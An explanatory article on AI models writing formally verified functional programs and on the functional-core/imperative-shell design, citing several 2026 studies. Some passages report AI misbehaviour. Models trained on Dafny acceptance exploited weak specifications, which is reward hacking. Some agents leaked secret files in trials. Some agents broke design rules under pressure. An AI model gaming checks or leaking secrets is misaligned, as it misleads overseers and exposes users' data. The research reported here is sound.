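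How a functional program is written can also affect whether a model proves it correct. *P³* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 plan its Lean programs before writing them. The model solved 69.8% of Verina when it planned only the program and 74.6% when it planned the program and proof together. This suggests that a model can improve its chances by choosing an algorithm that is easy to prove correct, but that algorithm may be impractical. *P³* warns that Verina sets no speed requirements, so a model can meet a specification with a program that is far too slow to use.

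Larger projects are still difficult. *Vero* (2026) gave agents 43 projects in Lean, each with several modules, and asked for both the code and the proofs. In August 2026, the best agent fully completed 27 of them. *Vero* attributes the failures to trouble organising a whole repository rather than to weakness at individual proofs. The benchmark mostly leaves out concurrent systems, so it barely tests proofs involving shared state.

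### A compression library with a proof

Models have also written and verified software that people might use. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes how his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude create lean-zip, a Lean conversion of the widely used C compression library zlib. Claude wrote a readable version that passed zlib's existing tests, then stated and proved theorems about it with little human guidance.

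Its main theorem is about the *round trip* of compressing data and decompressing it again. In simplified form, it says:

decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data

This holds for any data up to the size limit, at any compression level. The first version covered only data under one gigabyte, a bound Claude chose to make the proof work. In a later version, shown in Lean's slides from June 2026, the caller sets the limit.

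The theorem can be this short because both functions are pure. A library that stores its progress between calls, as SymCrypt's SHA-3 implementation does, would need a theorem that also describes the stored data.

However, the equation would still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, without compressing anything. It would also hold if both implemented the zlib format incorrectly in the same way, but then lean-zip couldn't open files made by other programs. The existing tests should catch both problems, so they remain useful alongside the proof.

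Agents have since made lean-zip faster, with Lean checking the proof after each change. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust. Other libraries were faster than both, and lean-zip used more memory.

Functional code usually copies data instead of changing it. A functional program can still be this fast because Lean changes an array in place if nothing else in the program refers to it, so no other code could notice the change. But ImperialViolet points out that a small edit that leaves a second reference to a large array can make a program drastically slower, and Lean gives no warning.

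Safe optimisation is also simple to define for pure code. If the new function returns the same result as the old one for every input, it can replace the old one anywhere without changing the program's results. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) had agents rewrite functions from 17 code repositories that had been converted to Lean. The agents produced 92 faster versions, each with a proof that it behaves like the original.

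De Moura uses lean-zip to argue that people should verify far more software. He says AI now writes code faster than anyone can review it, but is also making proofs much easier to produce, when they used to take too much work for most software. Engineers would then spend more time writing specifications. He suggests that a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one.

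He prefers Lean to solvers for this, because a failed solver run gives a model little to learn from. The gains from feedback in *Eureka* support this point. The Dafny results show that solvers can still greatly help models that get only a few attempts, and *WybeCoder* combines the two approaches.

De Moura also says that a proof can't be gamed, unlike a set of tests. That is true only if the specification is right.

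### How can a proved program still be wrong?

Here is a Dafny program that is supposed to find the largest number in a list. The `ensures` line is its postcondition:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this, because 0 is at least 0. But for the list 5, 3, 7 the program returns 0 instead of 7. A good postcondition would require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Without the first requirement, a program that added up all the positive numbers would pass, since no number in the list can exceed that sum.

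The example is adapted from *Verified but Vacuous* by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), who also show that a program can pass verification with no postcondition. They reproduced an earlier system that has a model write Dafny code, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on the HumanEval problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had not proved that they gave the right answers.

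The expected answers were in lines such as `expect result == 7`. Dafny assumes these lines are true when it verifies a program and checks them only when the program runs, so they are just example tests. Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves useful properties, such as that the program eventually stops. The programs were also mostly right, with 92.6% of all attempts passing HumanEval's original tests. But a reader who saw only the 99.1% might think Dafny had proved the programs correct.

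Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, in which a model writes a specification from a description of the task and every proof must refer to that specification. Of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs for one set of simple tasks, 124 (11.5%) failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of those for contest problems. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though some failures could come from mistakes in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

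A correct program can have a poor specification. For the contest problems, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them also passed a stricter set of checks, which included testing whether the postcondition rejects wrong answers.

Weak specifications can inflate benchmark scores as well. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The problem affects both functional and imperative code. But someone specifying stateful code also has to state what the code must leave unchanged, and may forget to.

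Models can learn to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when Dafny accepted the result. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some accepted programs met a weak specification without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their answers, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

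A proof also covers only the code it is about. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura tells Lorica (2026) that you need to trust only the kernel to trust a result proved in Lean. This applies to the theorem, but running the program also involves other software.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes having a Claude agent search lean-zip for bugs using more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which kirancodes considers remarkable, but it did find two other bugs. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

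A 156-byte file could trigger either bug. The file gives a false, enormous size for its data, and lean-zip tells the runtime to read that much without checking the size. Depending on the size given, the program either runs out of memory or writes past the end of a buffer that is far too small. The round-trip theorem can't rule this out, because it is about pure functions from bytes to bytes, and the failure happens while the program is reading a file.

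## How much of a real program can be made pure, and what is left to check?

lean-zip's main theorem is about pure functions, and the bugs that kirancodes reported were in the code around them. Every useful program has some code like that, because a program without side effects can't open a file, save an order or charge a card.

One popular design puts a program's decisions in pure functions, called the *functional core*, and uses imperative code around them, called the *imperative shell*, to carry those decisions out. Gary Bernhardt's Destroy All Software screencast *Functional Core, Imperative Shell* shows a Twitter client built this way. Its core manages the tweets and turns them into text, while its shell handles user input, the screen, the database and the network. Jain recommended the design in *Simplify Your Code*, an October 2025 post on the Google Testing Blog, to programmers whose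 logic is mixed with database and network calls.

### An order service in two layers

Here is the design in a small service that processes orders:

```python
# Core
def decide(order, item, now):
    if order.quantity > item.stock:
        return [Reject(order.id)]
    price = item.sale_price if now < item.sale_ends else item.price
    return [Reserve(item.id, order.quantity),
            Charge(order.customer, order.quantity * price)]

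# Shell
def handle(order_id):
    order = db.load_order(order_id)
    item = db.load_item(order.item_id)
    for action in decide(order, item, clock.now()):
        carry_out(action)
```

`Reject`, `Reserve` and `Charge` only create records that describe an action. Nothing happens to the stock or the customer's card until the shell calls `carry_out`.

Suppose a customer orders three mugs. The shop has five, and they cost $10 each until a sale ends at midnight, then $12. The shell loads the order and the item, reads the clock, and passes all three to `decide`. At 11 p.m., `decide` returns two records, one to reserve three mugs and one to charge $30. At 1 a.m., the charge would be $36. The shell then does what the records describe. Fritzsche (2026), in *Functional Core / Imperative Shell for Agentic Coding*, uses the same sequence of loading, deciding and writing. He recommends naming files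 after these steps so that agents copy the structure.

To test what happens when the sale ends, you call `decide` twice with different times. If `decide` read the clock itself, you would need a fake clock.

A property-based test would also soon expose a bug, without needing a database or payment service. An order for −3 mugs passes the stock check, because −3 is less than 5, and `decide` returns a charge of −$30, which pays the customer.

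*Functional Objects and Shifting Boundaries* explains why the layers suit different tests. The core has many possible paths but depends on little, while the shell has few paths and depends on a lot. A team can therefore run thousands of quick tests on the core and a few slow ones on the shell:

| Part | What can go wrong | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Wrong price or stock rule | Property-based tests, proofs |
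| Data entering the core | Missing fields, negative quantities | Types, checks on incoming data |
| Shell | Wrong query, lost reply, repeated payment | Tests with a real database, recorded runs, simulation |
| Several requests at once | Two customers buy the last mug | Simulation, protocol models |

### Where does the transfer bug go?

The split doesn't remove the bank transfer bug by itself. A shell for `transfer_pure` might look like this:

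```python
def handle_transfer(source, dest, amount):
    new_source, new_dest = transfer_pure(
        db.read(source), db.read(dest), amount)
    db.write(source, new_source)
    db.write(dest, new_dest)
```

As in the first section, a transfer from an account to itself creates money, but the mistake is now in the shell. No test of the pure function can expose it, because the function receives two balances and an amount but no account names.

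A different core avoids the problem by returning changes instead of finished balances:

```python
def plan_transfer(source, dest, amount):
    return [(source, -amount), (dest, amount)]
```

The shell then adds each change to the balance the database holds at that moment. Moving 30 from an account to itself takes its balance from 100 to 70 and back to 100. The changes always add up to zero, which is easy to prove, so the total across the accounts is now guaranteed to stay the same as long as the shell applies each change exactly once. The value of a pure core therefore depends partly on how much its output leaves for the shell to work out.

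### What else stays in the shell?

Even with `plan_transfer`, money disappears if the program crashes between the two changes. Databases offer *transactions*, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all, but the shell has to use them.

A transaction in the shop's database doesn't cover the payment service, which an outside company runs. The service may charge the card but its reply get lost. If the shell then tries again, the customer may pay twice. A common remedy is to send the order's number with each attempt, so the service can detect a repeat.

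If a later step fails permanently, the shell has to undo the earlier ones, for instance by refunding the charge. OOFP's *Harness Engineering through Functional Programming* describes a workflow, taken from its audit of a TypeScript system, that paired each step with an undo action. This pairing makes a missing undo action easier to spot, but an undo action such as a refund can also fail.

Race conditions also stay in the shell. Suppose two customers order the last mug at the same moment. Both requests read a stock of 1, `decide` correctly approves each, and the shop sells a mug it doesn't have. To prevent this, the shell can have the database accept a reservation only if the stock hasn't changed since the shell read it. If it has changed, the shell loads the new stock and calls `decide` again. Repeating the call is safe because `decide` has no side effects.

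The team also needs to enforce permissions outside the core. A function's type can declare that it needs access to the production system, but *Harness Engineering* points out that this declaration doesn't stop an unrelated tool from bypassing the function. The team needs a sandbox or restricted credentials to prevent that.

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) gives some evidence of how much trouble this outer code causes. In the study, agents built the same web service under different requirements. Requiring a database lowered the share of passed checks by 14 percentage points for SQLite and 19 for PostgreSQL, compared with otherwise identical tasks. Of the 137 logic errors by Qwen3-Coder-Next, 47% were wrong database queries or crashes in database code, and only 12% were in the business rules. But the service mostly stores and retrieves articles, comments and user profiles,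 so it has few business rules to get wrong. A pure core would be a small part of such a program, but it could contain most of a tax calculator.

### How can a team check the shell?

A *contract* is a rule about the data that crosses a boundary. A contract that requires a quantity of at least 1 would reject the order for −3 mugs before it reached `decide`. Contracts can also check output, for instance by rejecting any set of transfers whose changes don't add up to zero.

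The team can also check totals while the program runs. CoinDesk's *DeFi Lender bZx Loses $8M in Third Attack This Year* reports that bZx noticed the theft when a single withdrawal cut the total value in its system by $2.6 million. This kind of check detects damage only after it has begun, but the team doesn't have to predict the cause.

If the shell logs every input to `decide` and every list of actions it returns, the team can test a new version of the code by running it on the old inputs and comparing the results. Each difference is either an intended change or a bug. Aver, a programming language for AI-written code, has tools that record and replay runs with side effects. However, a log covers only situations that have already come up, and the actions `decide` returned may not match what the payment service did.

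*Deterministic simulation* tests a program in situations that haven't come up yet. It replaces the clock, network and disk with simulated versions, and a single random seed determines everything they do. The simulator can delay a reply, lose it, or crash the program between two writes. After a failure, the tester can repeat the same run from its seed.

Simulation works only if the tester can replace every side effect. *Functional Programming Lessons in Imperative Code* recommends a structure that would allow this. The business logic reaches the outside world through an interface, which has a real version and a stand-in for tests. The real version also has its own tests. The simulation can still miss a failure that the simulated network never produces.

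A *protocol model* describes a system's states and the steps between them, and leaves out most of the code. TLA+ is a well-known language for writing such models, and its model checker can explore every order in which a small model's steps can happen.

A pure core also makes the shell easier to check, because there are fewer possible orders of steps to consider. When the two customers try to buy the last mug, each request reads the stock, calls `decide`, and writes the new stock. Those six steps can happen in 20 different orders. But `decide` neither reads nor changes anything shared, so its timing can't matter and the check can leave it out. The remaining four steps have six possible orders. In four of them, both requests read before either one writes, and the shop sells the mug twice. With three customers, leaving out `decide` reduces the number of orders from 1,680 to 90.

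A protocol model can describe a design correctly while the code does something else. Two recent projects try to narrow this gap. *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026) partly automates the translation of source code into pure functional models, where programs with side effects become state machines that pass their state explicitly. *ETAS* (2026) is a language for agent systems that enforces rules about which operations a program may request and in what order. In the order service, one rule could require a reservation before any charge. The rules are guaranteed to hold only if every operation goes through the system that enforces them.

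### Do agents keep to the design when told to?

No Longer Set's *Functional Core, Imperative Shell* recommends adding one sentence to an agent's instruction file to tell it that the project follows this pattern. Fritzsche expects the existing code to matter more. He argues that if a repository is full of shared services and helpers, an agent will produce more of them regardless of the prompt.

The closest test is a small pilot in Slater's *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (2025). Three models wrote a book-lending service whose business logic had to stay free of databases and outside libraries. To tempt them to break this rule, Slater also complained in the prompt that the code was too slow and demanded a cache. In five attempts each, GPT-5.1 never broke the rule, Claude 4.5 Sonnet broke it once and Llama 3 8B broke it four times.

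With only five attempts, a model that broke the rule 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Slater's check also looked only at which libraries the business rules imported, so a model could pass while writing impure code, such as a function that keeps a mutable cache in memory. A function that reads the clock isn't pure either, though Slater calls Claude's one violation minor because it only imported Python's `time` library.

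Dente and colleagues also found that agents mostly followed structural requirements. One requirement was to use separate layers for web requests, business logic and data access. Breaking a structural rule was the main cause of only 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failed runs. But requiring the layers lowered the share of passed checks by 9 percentage points, so the agents got more of the behaviour wrong. The layers didn't have to be pure. All the models tested came out before May 2026.

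Agents may stop following such rules during long sessions. Fritzsche's suggested instructions include a prohibition, "The core must not perform IO". *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that some models stop obeying prohibitions while still following positive instructions. Qwen 3.5 obeyed a ban on bullet points 60% of the time at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25, but kept including required items. Other models barely changed, and none of the tests involved code. Still, a positive instruction such as "put every database call in the shell" might be safer.

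In real projects, commits seem to rarely break rules about which parts of a program may import which. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, found breaches in 0.29% of commits with signs of an agent's help and 0.16% of other commits. There were only 14 breaches in total, so the difference could easily be chance.

A framework can hold a structure in place more firmly than a prompt. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, had Claude Opus 4.8 add sixty business rules, one after another, to the same web service. In one version, each rule went into an ordinary method. In the other, each rule was a separate function in a pipeline. Different instructions about structure rearranged the ordinary code much more than the pipeline. But measures of comprehension, cost and time all favoured the code that kept its logic in fewer places. (Sagenschneider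 works on OfficeFloor, the framework behind the pipeline, whose functions don't have to be pure.)

### Can a tool enforce purity?

Ordinary tests won't reliably show that an agent has broken the design, because an impure core can still return the right answers. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) found almost no association between whether an agent's patch passed its tests and whether it followed the project's design rules.

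In most languages, a team can add an automatic check, such as one that rejects any file in the core that imports the database library. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned written instructions into checks of this kind and showed agents the violations. Agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints, compared with 67.0% when they only had the instructions. Those constraints also covered commands and coding style, so the figures don't measure compliance with architectural rules alone. Code can also easily get past an import check by accident, because a Python function can open a file without importing anything or receive an object whose methods write to a database.

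Haskell's type system is stricter. In Haskell, the two layers of the order service would have types like these:

```haskell
decide :: Order -> Item -> Time -> [Action]
handle :: OrderId -> IO ()
```

`IO` marks a description of side effects. *Formalization and Implementation of Safe Destination Passing in Pure Functional Programming Settings* (2026) explains this description as an intention that the language's runtime later carries out. If an agent adds a database call to `decide`, the code no longer matches its type and the compiler rejects it. The agent could change the type to `IO [Action]` and update the callers, but a reviewer would see the new type in one line.

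In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), agents write Haskell programs that must pass the type checker before they run, and the types allow only the operations that a policy permits. Haskell has functions that hide side effects from the types, so the paper uses Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language that excludes them.

Unlike `IO`, *effect systems* distinguish between reading the clock and deleting a database, because they list the kinds of side effect a function may have. Ronacher (2026) suggests in *A Language For Agents* that a function should declare what it needs, such as the time or random numbers, so that a test can supply them.

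Languages can also control side effects through *capabilities*, which are values a program must hold to do something, such as write to a file. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an experimental feature of Scala that tracks capabilities in types. An agent worked on a project with secret files and could process the secrets only with functions that held no capabilities. A function that tried to send a secret somewhere didn't compile. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Without this protection, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 11 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2.

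The restrictions hardly affected the agents' success. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 points better when they wrote restricted Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. On real software issues, MiniMax scored 41.7% with the restrictions and 43.3% without them. But the restrictions applied only to the short programs through which the agents acted, not to the software they were fixing. The types also don't make the results correct, as Odersky and colleagues stress, so a pure `decide` can still charge the wrong price.

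### What does the design cost?

Copying data takes time and memory. To change one item in an array of a million while keeping the old version, a program has to copy the whole array. Functional languages often use trees instead. With 32 branches at each node, four levels hold just over a million items, and a change copies only one node per level, or 128 entries. But finding an item then takes four steps instead of one. A function can avoid much of this overhead by changing only its own local data. *Prism*, an experimental functional language, lets programmers write loops that do this, checks that the changes can't affect anything outside the function, and compiles the loops to code that updates the data in place.

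Moving decisions out of the database can make a program much slower. If the core chooses the cheapest of a million products, the shell must first load all of them, whereas a database with a suitable index could find the answer almost at once. A commenter on hwayne's forum post *Simplify Your Code* objects that applying the design to database code tends to give up query optimisation and transactions. A team can leave the search in the database, but then part of the decision is in the shell.

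The code may also be unfamiliar to the people who maintain it. *Functional Programming Lessons in Imperative Code* warns that copying Haskell's style into other languages fills the code with small functions and parentheses, and recommends separating whole modules instead. But a later programmer may not see why the modules were separated, and may undo the separation to simplify the code. Tracking side effects in types also complicates the surrounding code. Jane Street's *Fun with Algebraic Effects* says that once some code uses a *monad*, the kind of structure behind Haskell's `IO`, all the code that interacts with it has to account for the monad.

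Converting an old system to pure functions is harder than designing a new one around them. Of the 184 import rules that Ghimire and Damian checked, 33 were already broken when they were written, usually by older code, and nearly all of those stayed broken. A team can convert one function at a time by passing in the values the function reads and having it return a list of the changes it used to make. Each conversion can introduce bugs, and Hagatulah and colleagues found that the worst code was also the riskiest for their agent to refactor.

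Some programs have little code that can be made pure. A disk driver's main job is to change the state of a device, and a database's storage engine has to keep data safe while many users change it. Some parts can still be pure, such as the code that interprets a device's messages or the rule for choosing which stored page to drop from memory. The rest has to be checked with methods designed for stateful code, such as comparison with a simple reference model, Rust's ownership rules or separation logic.
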